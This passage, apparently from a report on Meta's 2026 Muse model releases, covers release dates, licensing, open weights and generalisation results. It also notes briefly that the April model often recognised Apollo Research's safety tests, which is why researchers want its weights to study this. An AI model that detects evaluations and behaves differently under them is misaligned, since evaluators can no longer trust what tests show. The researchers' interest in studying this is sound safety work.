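| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | A version with extra safety training, Muse Spark Open, published October 15 |
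| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Closed |

Few developers would choose the April model over Muse Spark Open, but researchers still have a reason to want it. It often recognised Apollo Research's tests, and they can't examine its internals without the weights. They can study the same behaviour in Muse Spark Open, but that model was trained differently, so the results would not settle the question for the April model.

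Meta released the weights of version 1.2 after keeping them closed for ten weeks. By then it was selling version 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder series. Meta offered the standard Muse Wonder model through the API and Muse Code, and limited Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). That announcement compares both models with their rivals and links to a fuller report, although Kitson wrote that Meta had released no performance data for the series.

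Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of task it had focused on in later training and on kinds it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than expected from Muse Spark's results, even after allowing for its higher scores on the familiar ones. Meta attributed the difference to a larger and stronger base model. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as version 1.3, so a developer could fine-tune it to do well at a chosen job but probably couldn't give it Muse Wonder's wider range.
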